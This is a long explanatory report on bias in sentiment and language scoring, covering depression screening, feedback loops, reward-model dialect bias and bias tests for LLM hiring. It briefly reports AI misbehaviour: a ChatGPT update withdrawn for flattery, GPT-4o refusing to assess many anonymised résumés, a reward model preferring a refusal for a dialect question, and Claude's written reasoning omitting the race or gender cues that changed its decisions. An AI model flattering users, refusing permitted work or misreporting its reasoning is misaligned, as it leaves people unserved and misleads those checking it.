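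Researchers and public health officials have also tested programs that look for rises in depression across a population, according to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*. If these programs miss depression in Black people, a health department could underestimate the need for services in Black neighbourhoods. Word counts could also lead it to overestimate need. Mayor and Bietti's *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities* analysed about 30 million US tweets grouped by county and found more depression-related language among ethnic minorities. That could reflect real hardship, misread dialect or both.

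Some screening tools were already in use by 2021. Aguirre and colleagues give the example of Bark, a parental monitoring app, and say dashboards based on similar methods were starting to reach patients and clinicians. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) argues that LLMs are entering mental-health work faster than researchers can evaluate them.

There is much less evidence on employers, insurers and social media platforms. None of these studies follows a person's score to a decision about a job, an insurance policy or an account, so they can't show how often such decisions happen or whom they harm. A clinic can ask its patients to fill in the PHQ-9, but an employer or insurer that scored public posts could label people as depressed without asking them, and those people might never learn of the label or be able to correct it.

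## How skewed scores feed back into systems that learn

A biased score can change who gets hired, which customers stay and how people write. Those people's data may then train the next version of the system, creating a feedback loop in which the system's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

Some classifiers never learn from new data. VADER, for example, will score "horrible" at -2.5 until somebody edits its word list. But if a developer keeps retraining a system, its scores can skew the new data in four ways.

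| Loop | What the system scores | What changes | What it learns from next | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing outcomes | Applicants or borrowers | Low scorers get no job or loan | Only the people it accepted | Invented examples |
| Departure | Users' speech or writing | Badly served users leave | Mostly the users who stay | Simulations, one based on a survey |
| Recommendations | Customers' reviews | Critical customers get worse suggestions | Reactions to those suggestions | Tests on stored reviews |
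| Adaptation | Reports, applications and other work | People write for the software | Text aimed at the software | Field data and experiments |

### People who are screened out

An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 applicants use a dialect phrase that the software scores as negative. Half of those 200 would do the job well, as would half of the other 800, but the software rejects everyone who used the phrase.

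If the employer retrains the software only on the job performance of the people it hired, the new data contain no examples of the phrase that could correct the old penalty, so the penalty is likely to remain. If the employer instead trains the software to predict who passed last time, all 200 applicants who used the phrase count as failures, and the phrase perfectly predicts rejection in the new data. The new version may then reject even an excellent letter that the old one would have passed.

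The loop can correct itself if some of the underrated applicants get jobs. Suppose the software takes 0.03 off the score of every applicant in one group. A member of that group who scores 0.70 should have scored 0.73, so if the scores predict performance at all, the group's hires will do slightly better than other hires with the same score. Software that learns from job performance can detect this difference and reduce the penalty. But if the employer measures performance by customer ratings, customers' prejudice may hide the difference.

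Lenders have the same problem, because a model trained only on funded loans, such as the one built by Netzer and colleagues, can't learn how rejected borrowers would have behaved. None of the hiring studies described earlier followed language-scoring software through retraining, so it is unknown how often this loop occurs.

### Users who leave

Rejected applicants may also stop applying, as *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) assumes in its model of loans and jobs. In other services, people leave because the software keeps making mistakes.

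*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models departures by calculating a group's size in the next round as its current size multiplied by the share who stay, plus any newcomers.

Suppose a voice-controlled app has 80 users who speak standard English and 20 who speak a dialect it often misunderstands. Each month, 95% of the first group and 85% of the second stay, and nobody joins. After five months, 80 × 0.95⁵ = 61.9 standard English speakers and 20 × 0.85⁵ = 8.9 dialect speakers remain. Dialect speakers have fallen from 20% to about 12.5% of the users, and therefore of the new training data.

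This would become a feedback loop if the app got worse at handling the dialect as the dialect's share of the data shrank, causing more dialect speakers to leave. In the next table, four standard speakers and one dialect speaker join each month. In the last row, the percentage of dialect speakers who stay also drops by one point for every point that dialect speakers fall below 20% of users.

| Assumption | Dialect speakers' share after five months | Share in the long run |
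|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 12.5% | Approaches 0% |
| Newcomers join, and retention stays the same | 13.6% | 7.7% |
| Newcomers join, and retention falls with the group's share | 11.7% | 3.9% |

In the second row, each group stops changing size when as many people join as leave. This happens at 4 / 0.05 = 80 standard speakers and 1 / 0.15 = 6.7 dialect speakers. The feedback in the last row halves the dialect speakers' long-run share, but newcomers keep it from reaching zero. Newcomers also make the damage reversible. If the company improves the app until 95% of dialect speakers stay, their number will climb back to 1 / 0.05 = 20.

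A loop can also start between groups of equal size, as in this example adapted from a mathematical one by Hashimoto and colleagues. Suppose one group uses "sick" as praise, worth +1, and an equally large group uses it as a complaint, worth -1. The developer gives the word the average score, 0, which is equally wrong for both groups. If slightly more people from the first group happen to keep using the software, the average moves towards +1. The software then works better for the first group, so more of its members stay next time.

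In this example, the loss is the squared difference between the word's value and the user's meaning, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). At the start, the loss is 1 for everyone, so 37% of each group stay. Although equal numbers join each group in every round, any small imbalance grows, at first by about 10% a round, until the word's value matches one group's meaning.

Less patient users would make the loop more stable. With the same kind of formula, a small imbalance shrinks if fewer than about 28% of users stay each round, because most of the data then come from newcomers, who are evenly split.

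Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that was at first about equally accurate for two groups of the same size. Small random differences built up, and after 500 rounds the data included almost nobody from one group.

Their test closest to real use drew on 1,000 survey responses about autocomplete software, which suggests the next word. They trained versions of the software on tweets with different shares of African American English. Each participant retyped ten tweets in either that dialect or standard English, then said whether they would keep using the software. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink, rather than tracking whether people actually left. Participants were also copying other people's tweets, so those who typed the dialect may not have spoken it themselves.

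### Recommendations learned from reviews

A recommender system predicts how much a customer will like each product and suggests the ones with the highest predictions. Some of these systems learn from the text of reviews as well as from star ratings. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that many recommenders were more accurate for customers who gave positive feedback than for critical customers, and for well-reviewed items than for poorly reviewed ones. They called this sentiment bias. The positive customers had not given more ratings or written longer reviews, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap.

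*Counterfactual Inference for Eliminating Sentiment Bias in Recommender Systems* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap again on reviews from Amazon and Yelp. It compared the 10% of customers whose reviews were most negative with the 10% whose reviews were most positive. It measured squared error, so a prediction two stars off counted as 4. The table shows how much larger the average squared error was for the negative group.

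| Reviews | No correction | Lin and colleagues' correction | Pan and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gourmet food | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Video games | 2.28 | 1.98 | 1.20 |
| Kindle books | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Electronics | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Yelp | 2.10 | 1.77 | 1.29 |

Lin and colleagues' correction adds penalties during training. Pan and colleagues instead estimate how much the sentiment of the reviews contributes to each predicted rating, then subtract part of that contribution. Both narrowed the gap for critical customers in all five collections, but neither came close to removing it. Pan and colleagues' method also widened the gap between poorly reviewed and well-reviewed gourmet foods from 0.81 to 1.02. The large improvement for video games is doubtful because the paper gives two different overall errors for the uncorrected system, 1.09 and 1.53.

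Some of the gap may reflect how people give star ratings. If most ratings are high, a system that predicts four or five stars for everybody will be nearly right about satisfied customers and badly wrong about critical ones. The researchers also used TextBlob to measure the sentiment of the reviews. Because TextBlob gives the word "blind" a negative score, a customer who often mentions being blind could count as critical despite giving good ratings.

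These results could be the first step in a feedback loop. A critical customer who gets poor suggestions may write more negative reviews or leave the site. An unusual product may reach fewer of the people who would like it, and so collect fewer good reviews. But the tests only involved predicting stored ratings, and nobody received a recommendation, so they don't show that either effect occurs.

The 2021 paper *Deconfounded Recommendation for Alleviating Bias Amplification* explains that recommender systems trained on uneven histories tend to recommend too many items from the larger groups. If 70% of the films somebody watched were thrillers, thrillers might make up 80% of the suggestions. If the person watches them, their history will become even more uneven.

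Recommender systems don't always amplify a skew, though. *Towards Analyzing the Bias of News Recommender Systems* (2022) compared the sentiment of recommended articles with that of articles users had already read. In seven of eight cases, the recommendations were marginally less negative than the users' own reading. But most of the recommenders that used only text still chose articles more negative than the average article available. A reader could therefore get more negative news than a random selection would provide, but no more negative than what they already read.

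### Writing for the software

Companies know that software scores their annual reports. Automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which summarizes research on how companies responded.

*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether companies changed their wording after Loughran and McDonald published their finance lexicon in 2011. It compared companies whose reports attracted many automated downloads with those whose reports attracted few. Before 2011, both groups followed the same trend in their use of the lexicon's negative words relative to those on the older Harvard list. Afterwards, the companies with many automated downloads cut back more on the new lexicon's words.

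A one-standard-deviation increase in automated downloads was associated with an extra drop of about 5% in these words. Use of the Harvard list's negative words did not fall in the same way, so companies may have replaced words on the new list with synonyms.

Softening bad news has drawbacks as well as benefits. Companies that needed outside funding were more likely to avoid the listed words, while those at greater risk of lawsuits were less likely to. If softening had no drawbacks, every company would do it and investors would soon learn nothing from the words.

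The same thing seems to have happened with newer software. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, negative sentiment as measured by BERT fell more at companies whose investors had more AI expertise. On earnings calls, executives sounded more positive and excited at companies likely to have more machine readers. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up.

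This evidence comes from real companies, and the similar trends before 2011 make a coincidence less likely. But companies with many automated downloads tend to be larger, and they may have changed their writing for other reasons. The research also covers only half of the loop, because it doesn't show what software learned from the softened reports. If mild words now accompany falling share prices, a retrained classifier could learn to treat them as bad news. That could partly undo the companies' efforts, and a company that used those words literally would score too low.

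Job applicants also adapt to AI assessment. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves higher for analytical thinking than those who expected a person (6.00 compared with 5.59 out of 7) and lower for intuition (4.20 compared with 4.82). They also believed more strongly that an AI assessor would value analytical qualities, which helped to explain the difference.

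Applicants who believe that hiding their warmth will help them may be wrong. A video interview system like Autoview, which can score "positive emotion", might mark them down for it. If the employer then trains new software on these interviews, the software will learn from how applicants chose to present themselves.

Most of this evidence comes from imagined applications, but Goergen and colleagues also advertised an event-planning job on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and received 278 applications. Applicants who expected AI assessment rated themselves an average of 4.41 on a scale from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical), compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human recruiter. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment, so this result is less certain than those from the experiments.

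*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an experiment in which people worked differently when an AI assessed them. The 208 participants wrote captions for 20 photographs and received a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. The researchers randomly assigned them to assessment by ChatGPT or by a graduate student. Those assessed by ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, but spent less time on each, 85 seconds instead of 94. Their captions were of lower quality than the other group's captions of similar length, whether people or an LLM graded them.

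They were also more likely to use outside tools, with the share rising from about 10% to 20%. This doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with outside help tended to be better. If an employer trained new software on such captions, the software would learn from writing that differs from what people produce for a human reader.

### How approval trains language models

LLMs often learn from scores that measure approval instead of sentiment. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that people are more likely to prefer. They then train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A bias in the reward model can therefore influence every answer the LLM later gives, even if users never see the scores.

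In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also called African American English. They took 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite everything in the dialect. All 17 models then chose the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

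In one example, a reward model scored answers to the question "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?" It gave a higher score to an answer that offered sympathy and suggested a vet when the question was in standard English, but to an answer that refused to help when the question was in dialect.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to standard English answers than to the same answers in the dialect. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference. The dialect's lower scores in the first test may therefore be partly due to unnatural wording in the software's translations.

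The texts written by people have problems too. Most are tweets from the paired collection that Harvey and colleagues criticise, and reward models don't usually score social media posts that come without a question. The drop in accuracy is the clearest sign of worse service, but it too depends on machine translations.

Even when the question was in the dialect, all 17 models scored a standard English answer higher. Whether this is harmful depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. A chatbot can serve dialect speakers well without imitating them if it interprets their questions correctly.

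The study tested reward models, not finished LLMs, so it can't show how much of the bias reaches users. If it does reach them, dialect speakers may switch to standard English to get better results, as some speakers reported doing with language technology in interviews cited by Mire and colleagues. Conversation records would then contain less dialect, and the next model would have fewer examples of it to learn from.

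Before training a model, developers often filter harmful text out of the data, but Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that these filters disproportionately flag text written by or about minorities. A classifier that mistakes joking in a dialect for abuse could therefore remove it from the data and leave the next model less able to understand that dialect.

An approval signal can also be skewed without treating any group differently. If people of every background prefer answers that flatter them, a reward model trained on their choices will favour flattery, and comparing groups would not reveal the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too agreeable.

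### Breaking a loop

The employer that rejected all 200 applicants who used the dialect phrase could discover its mistake through random exploration, which means occasionally ignoring the score. It could hire a random tenth of them anyway. If about ten of those 20 people do well, the result contradicts the score's penalty for the phrase. Each of the 20 had a one-in-ten chance of being hired, so the employer can count each of them ten times in the new training data to represent all 200.

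A sample of twenty people gives only a rough estimate. If ten of them do well, the true share could be from about 30% to 70%. Five hiring rounds would bring the sample to about 100 people and narrow the range to roughly 40% to 60%. Random selection is also riskier in some settings than in others. A shopping site risks very little by showing a few random products, whereas a lender could lose money on each random loan. A clinic can give the PHQ-9 to a random sample of patients whom its software did not flag, which takes only a few minutes per patient.

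Labels from outside the system can help without changing how anyone is treated. They record judgements or outcomes that don't depend on the system's decisions, such as ratings by readers fluent in a dialect or delivery times. Another example is Avery and colleagues' search for applicants on LinkedIn a year later, which didn't depend on one employer hiring them. If other employers had used the same software, though, its errors could have affected those careers too.

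Developers can also change the system's training goal, an approach covered in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of methods tested in changing environments. Hashimoto and colleagues tried a goal that ignores examples with small errors and gives extra weight to those with large ones. Developers don't need to know which group a user belongs to. In their autocomplete test, this method raised the share of participants with African American English tweets who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%, and only slightly lowered the share for those with standard English tweets.

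The method treats large errors the same whether they come from a neglected dialect or from a spammer, so bad data can distort its results. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using it for high-stakes decisions like loans or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that face discrimination.

When people adapt to the software, even carefully collected old labels become unreliable. An employer that announces AI scoring needs newly labelled answers from applicants who knew AI would score them, because earlier applicants had less reason to present themselves as analytical.

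## Testing for bias and reducing it

Random exploration and fresh labels can correct a system that is already making decisions. A company can also look for bias before the scores affect anyone's application or complaint. Most tests only involve entering texts and comparing their scores, so the company doesn't need to know how the software works.

### Four tests

In an invented example, a classifier lowers the score of every text in a certain dialect by 0.03, but swapping one name for another doesn't change the score. The table shows how it would do on the four usual tests.

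| Test | What the tester compares | Result for this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Paired sentences | Two copies of a text with different names | Passes, because names have no effect |
| Accuracy by group | How closely scores follow human ratings within each group | Passes if the tester uses correlations, because the deduction doesn't change the order of the dialect texts |
| Score gap at equal human rating | The scores of texts from each group that people rated the same | Fails, if the raters understand the dialect |
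| Selection rates | The share of each group that passes the cut-off | Fails only if the cut-off is strict and there are enough people |

A paired-sentence test is useful because the tester knows in advance that two versions of a text should get the same score. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for 6,006 real American job advertisements. Both applicants in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. Fourteen LLMs answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

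Only pairs with two different answers count as evidence of bias. With GPT-3.5, the oldest model, only the white applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the imbalance. The test statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

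Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. A company therefore has to repeat the test whenever its vendor changes the model, and a fixed correction worked out for the old model could make the new one more biased.

Testing many models also raises the chance of a false alarm. If all 14 had been fair, there would still have been about a 50% chance of at least one "significant" gap at the usual 5% level. Two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names are no longer significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

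LLMs can give different scores to the same text. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five LLMs score Japanese résumés with male and female names. Removing the names made the two versions of each résumé identical, but the four models that could be analysed scored them differently in 17% of pairs. Testers should include some identical pairs to measure how much of the variation is random.

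The result of a bias test also depends on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered women lower pay. An employer that wants an LLM to suggest salaries would learn little from testing its hiring recommendations.

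### Artificial sentences

Critics of paired-sentence tests object that the sentences are unrealistic. A sentence such as "I saw Darnell in the market" is short and gives little context, while a real application comes with a job description, a company's instructions and other details. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the effect of adding such details. They gave four open-weight LLMs an instruction not to discriminate and résumés with different names. With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points. When they added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap rose to as much as 11 points.

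A company that had run only the simple test would have approved all four models. A safer test uses the prompt, instructions and kind of text that the company will use in practice, and includes several wordings. If the gap changes direction from one wording to the next, the average gap is a poor guide to how the system will behave.

Real sentences help, but replacing a word in them can still change the meaning. This happened with some of the blog sentences about "old" people when Díaz and colleagues replaced "old" with "young". Templates are still useful for finding which word causes a gap, but they are much weaker evidence that a system is fair.

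### Biased labels

Measuring accuracy and comparing groups' scores on texts that people rated equally both use real texts, but they rely on the human ratings being fair. Suppose texts from groups A and B deserve an average of 70 points. The raters give A's texts an average of 70 but B's only 65 because they find B's dialect rude, and the software learns to do the same. It then gives 65 to texts from either group that the raters gave 65. Comparing the groups' scores at that rating therefore shows no gap, because the ratings have the same bias as the software.

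Booth and colleagues recommend training raters to use a common standard, choosing a diverse panel, checking how well the raters agree and removing unreliable ones. But raters who agree can still share a prejudice. In Booth and colleagues' study of 733 mock interviews, the raters had one to two hours of training and reached moderate agreement. The researchers also compared the ratings with ability tests that the applicants had taken and found weak correlations, 0.15 for general mental ability and 0.22 for verbal ability.

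Random errors in the human ratings can create the opposite problem, a gap where the software is fair. Suppose the true values average 70 for group A's texts and 60 for group B's, and half of the variation in ratings within each group is random. Among texts rated 65, those from group A were probably rated too low and have a true average of 67.5, while those from group B were probably rated too high and have a true average of 62.5. A perfectly accurate classifier would show a 5-point gap between the groups for texts that people rated the same. Having more people rate each text reduces this effect.

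Testing with paired sentences or comparing selection rates requires no labels, so both methods are useful when a company doubts its raters. But selection rates can differ because the groups' answers really differ, and comparing the rates can't separate that from error.

### How many people a test needs

Selection rates also require far more people than most employers have. Suppose the true rates are 10% for one group and 8% for the other, which is exactly on the boundary of the four-fifths rule. The tester wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The number of people needed in each group is approximately

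*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group.

| Comparison | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Selection rates of 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
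| Selection rates of 10% and 6.9% | 1,260 |
| Selection rates of 50% and 40% | 380 |
| Average scores 0.2 standard deviations apart | 390 |

The second and fourth rows describe the same classifier, which took 0.03 off the score of every cover letter from group B. Comparing average scores needs less than a third as many people as comparing selection rates at the strict cut-off, because it uses everyone's score instead of only whether they passed. The employer still has to check the selection rates, because groups with the same average can pass at different rates if their scores have different spreads.

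A tester with 262 people per group, as in Booth and colleagues' comparison of men and women, could reliably detect a fall from 10% to about 4%, but not one from 10% to 8%. A small employer that finds "no significant difference" may have too few applicants to detect one. It could combine several years of data, provided the software and the cut-off stayed the same, or ask the vendor for results from similar jobs.

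Paired tests need fewer texts because each applicant has an exact match. If 5.8% of pairs get two different answers, as with GPT-3.5, about 1,100 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 2 percentage points. The tester can also create as many pairs as needed, while an employer has a limited number of applicants. Pairs built from the same job advertisement are not fully independent, so the tester should use many advertisements. Gao and colleagues used four pairs per advertisement and adjusted their statistics to account for this.

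### Changing the data or the word list

Once a test has found a gap, the most direct correction is to remove its source, which for a trained classifier may be a small part of the training data. Díaz and colleagues trained one classifier on more than a million tweets and another on the same set without the 13,781 tweets that contained "old" or "young". Software had labelled the tweets as positive or negative from their emoticons.

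They then tested both classifiers on 169 blog sentences about age. The first classifier's average predicted probability that a sentence was positive was 0.067 higher for the "young" versions than for the "old" versions. For the second, the difference was 0.006, about 90% smaller. This remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small enough that the true difference could be as high as 0.05.

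The filter removed less than 2% of the data, but it left the classifier with little data on "old" in phrases like "same old excuses", where the word does carry sentiment. Díaz and colleagues don't report how accuracy on other tweets changed. Their classifier ignored word order and gave each word its own weight. They warn that the method may not work on models that process whole sentences, and that it doesn't remove indirect associations. A company that buys a classifier usually can't use this method because it has no access to the training data.

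Developers can instead rebalance the data by training on equal numbers of texts from each group. This can narrow a gap mainly by making the classifier worse for everyone else, as in Aguirre and colleagues' depression study. Collecting more text from the smaller group costs more but doesn't require discarding any from the larger one.

A lexicon is easier to repair because its owner can edit the values directly. Zhiltsova and colleagues listed every pair of synonyms, such as "deficit" and "shortage", that a tool scored differently. They gave the word of French or Spanish origin the same value as its partner, adding it to the lexicon if it was missing. Afterwards, sentences with the Spanish pairs got identical scores in all four tools. The French pairs no longer differed significantly in sentences about anger, fear or sadness, but two tools still scored them differently in sentences about joy.

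SentimentR had trouble with synonyms of more than one word. It split "dress shop", the synonym for "boutique", and scored the two words separately. TextBlob stores several values for a word with several meanings, so one replacement was not enough.

These results show only that the edits worked on the word pairs the researchers had changed, in the one sentence template they had used to find them. Real second-language writing would be a much harder test. The method also assumes that the other word in each pair has the right value. Still, a company that uses TextBlob could set "blind" to zero in a few minutes, and anyone could check the change, though "blind rage" would lose some of its negative score.

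### Removing features or penalising gaps

A trained model that combines thousands of features has no single value that can be edited to remove bias. Booth and colleagues compared two ways to reduce gender bias in such a model. The first standardised each feature separately for men and women, so that a man's loudness, for example, was measured only against other men's. The second removed features that revealed gender. The researchers trained another model to predict each applicant's gender, deleted the ten features it relied on most, and repeated this until its predictions were no better than chance.

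The table shows the average results. In the second column, 0.5 means the features reveal nothing about gender and 1 means they reveal it perfectly.

| Model | Gender revealed | Correlation with human ratings | Extra accuracy for women | Ratio of selection rates (top 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, voice and face | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Standardised within gender | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
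| Gender-revealing features removed | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Words only, no correction | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |

Standardising within gender did not reduce accuracy but hardly helped, and US employment law forbids adjusting scores by sex anyway. When the researchers applied it to words alone, it made gender easier to guess, raising the figure from 0.73 to 0.99, probably because a word an applicant never used becomes a different number for men than for women.

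Removing features eliminated the difference in accuracy between men and women but made the model noticeably less accurate overall. Some of the deleted features must have helped predict both gender and the ratings. An employer might reasonably prefer the simpler choice of scoring only words, which removes about half of the difference with almost no loss of accuracy. The selection ratios are too close to chance to show which approach is better.

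A developer can also discourage gaps during training. Normally, training makes the prediction error as small as possible. With a penalty, it minimises

error + λ × (gap between groups)²

where the developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. Suppose enthusiastic wording helps to predict the raters' scores but creates a gap of 0.2 standard deviations when the model uses it fully. If the error is a squared error and the model gives the wording a fraction *w* of its full weight, the gap shrinks to 0.2*w*, and the model keeps 1 − (1 − *w*)² of the accuracy that the wording added. At half weight the gap is halved, but the model keeps 75% of the added accuracy. Closing the rest of the gap costs the other 75%. A moderate penalty can therefore be a good bargain even when a complete correction is not.

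Training with the penalty requires data on each person's group, but scoring new applicants does not. The penalty also pushes the groups' average scores together even when one group gave better answers. HireVue's training and Lin and colleagues' correction for recommender systems both use this general kind of penalty.

### Instructions to an LLM

A company that rents an LLM can't retrain it, but can instruct it to be fair. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. All of them worked in the simple test. But when the prompt also described Meta's culture, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants with the same résumé.

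Every significant gap favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about as large. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

Newer trials also found that instructions are unreliable. Hoffstedde and colleagues told five LLMs, in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and gender. The average advantage for women was 0.16 points on a ten-point scale without the instruction and 0.14 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. For Llama 3.3, the advantage was significant only with the instruction. The researchers tested only one wording, so another might work better. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several prompting methods on the small model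 Llama 3 8B. Most left the model's existing bias almost unchanged. A method based on causal reasoning weakened the link between the bias before and after prompting, but its accuracy was about 90%, compared with 94% for the other methods.

Asking models for an explanation did not consistently reduce bias either in Gerszberg and colleagues' tests of older models, and it made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

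An instruction can reduce the gap between groups while moving individual decisions further from those the model would make without knowing race or gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) uses 65 scenarios about decisions such as loans and promotions. Each has eight versions with different races and genders, plus a "blind" version that mentions neither. The table gives the average distance, in log-odds, between the model's answers to the eight versions and its answer to the blind one. A distance of 1.34 means that the odds of a "yes" differ by a factor of almost four.

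| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave to the blind version. Telling them to ignore race and gender made both models more likely to answer "yes" than in the blind version. An applicant might welcome that, but a lender who changed the prompt to prevent discrimination could approve more bad loans.

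### Hiding the cue or editing the model

Christian and Mazor got much better results by showing each model the answer that a copy of itself had given to the blind version. The models usually followed it, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. A company could save a step by using the blind answer directly, but it shouldn't rely on the model to remove the details. When GPT-4.1 could write its own blind version, it did so at most 35% of the time, and 18% to 33% of those versions still contained words like "he" or "she".

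Hoffstedde and colleagues used separate software to replace names with a placeholder, which removed nearly all of the advantage for women. This was bound to happen, because the names were the only difference between the male and female résumés. But the placeholders unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the résumés containing them.

Real résumés contain clues other than names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that were associated with different ethnic groups and genders but not required for the job. Gemini 3 Flash still identified the applicant's ethnicity almost perfectly, mostly from the languages. Across 18 LLMs, the results tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical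 details, such as volunteering at a mosque, so the clues in an ordinary résumé would often be weaker. Deleting all such clues would also remove useful information, such as a second language for a job that involves customers.

Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem by editing the model instead of the résumé. An LLM represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups, and the difference between the averages gave a direction that tracks race or gender. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction and left everything else alone. In symbols,

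*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

where *v* is the original list of numbers, *u* is the direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint. If one group averages 3 along this direction and the other −1, the midpoint is 1, and an applicant at 2.6 moves down by 1.6.

The edit reduced gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network, though the researchers had found the direction using different texts. The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 and 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models.

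This is the strongest result among the corrections for LLMs, but only someone with access to a model's internals can use the method, which rules out most customers of commercial models. The study compared Black with white applicants and men with women, but it did not cover disability, age or dialect, and its prompts had no detailed job descriptions. An edit could also change more than intended. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that strengthening or weakening a model's internal representation of expertise noticeably changed its hiring decisions. A developer who edits the direction for race should therefore check that the edit has not changed how the model rates competence.

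### Abstaining, reviewing or leaving the score out

Sometimes it is better for software to abstain, meaning that it gives no score to a text it is likely to misjudge. This works best when the software can detect its likely errors, as when a speech recogniser reports low confidence in a transcript, and when somebody has time to judge the unscored texts. It does not prevent mistakes made with high confidence, such as labelling a joke in dialect as angry.

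Abstaining can also create a new inequality. Suppose a hiring system abstains on 5% of one group's interviews and 25% of another's. The second group gets more human attention if a recruiter watches those interviews promptly, but if the recruiter never watches them, a quarter of that group is rejected without being scored.

Human review suits rare and serious decisions, such as an alert about suicide risk. The reviewer should read or hear the original text or recording and form a view before seeing the score. Christian and Mazor cite research showing that people struggle to judge as if they didn't know something, even when they are instructed or rewarded to do so. An LLM's explanation is a poor substitute for the original. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and neither race nor gender appeared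 in its written reasoning.

Reviewers also need to see some of the cases the software did not flag. Nurses who checked only flagged patients could clear every false alarm without finding anyone whose depression the software had missed.

Dropping the sentiment score makes sense when it adds little to the decision. An employer can check this by comparing predictions of job performance made with and without it. In the earlier example that combined sentiment with a fair work test, dropping sentiment would make the two groups' pass rates equal, and the employer would lose nothing unless cheerful cover letters predict good work. After dropping the score, the employer should test the remaining features again, because a retrained model may rely more on something related, such as word length.

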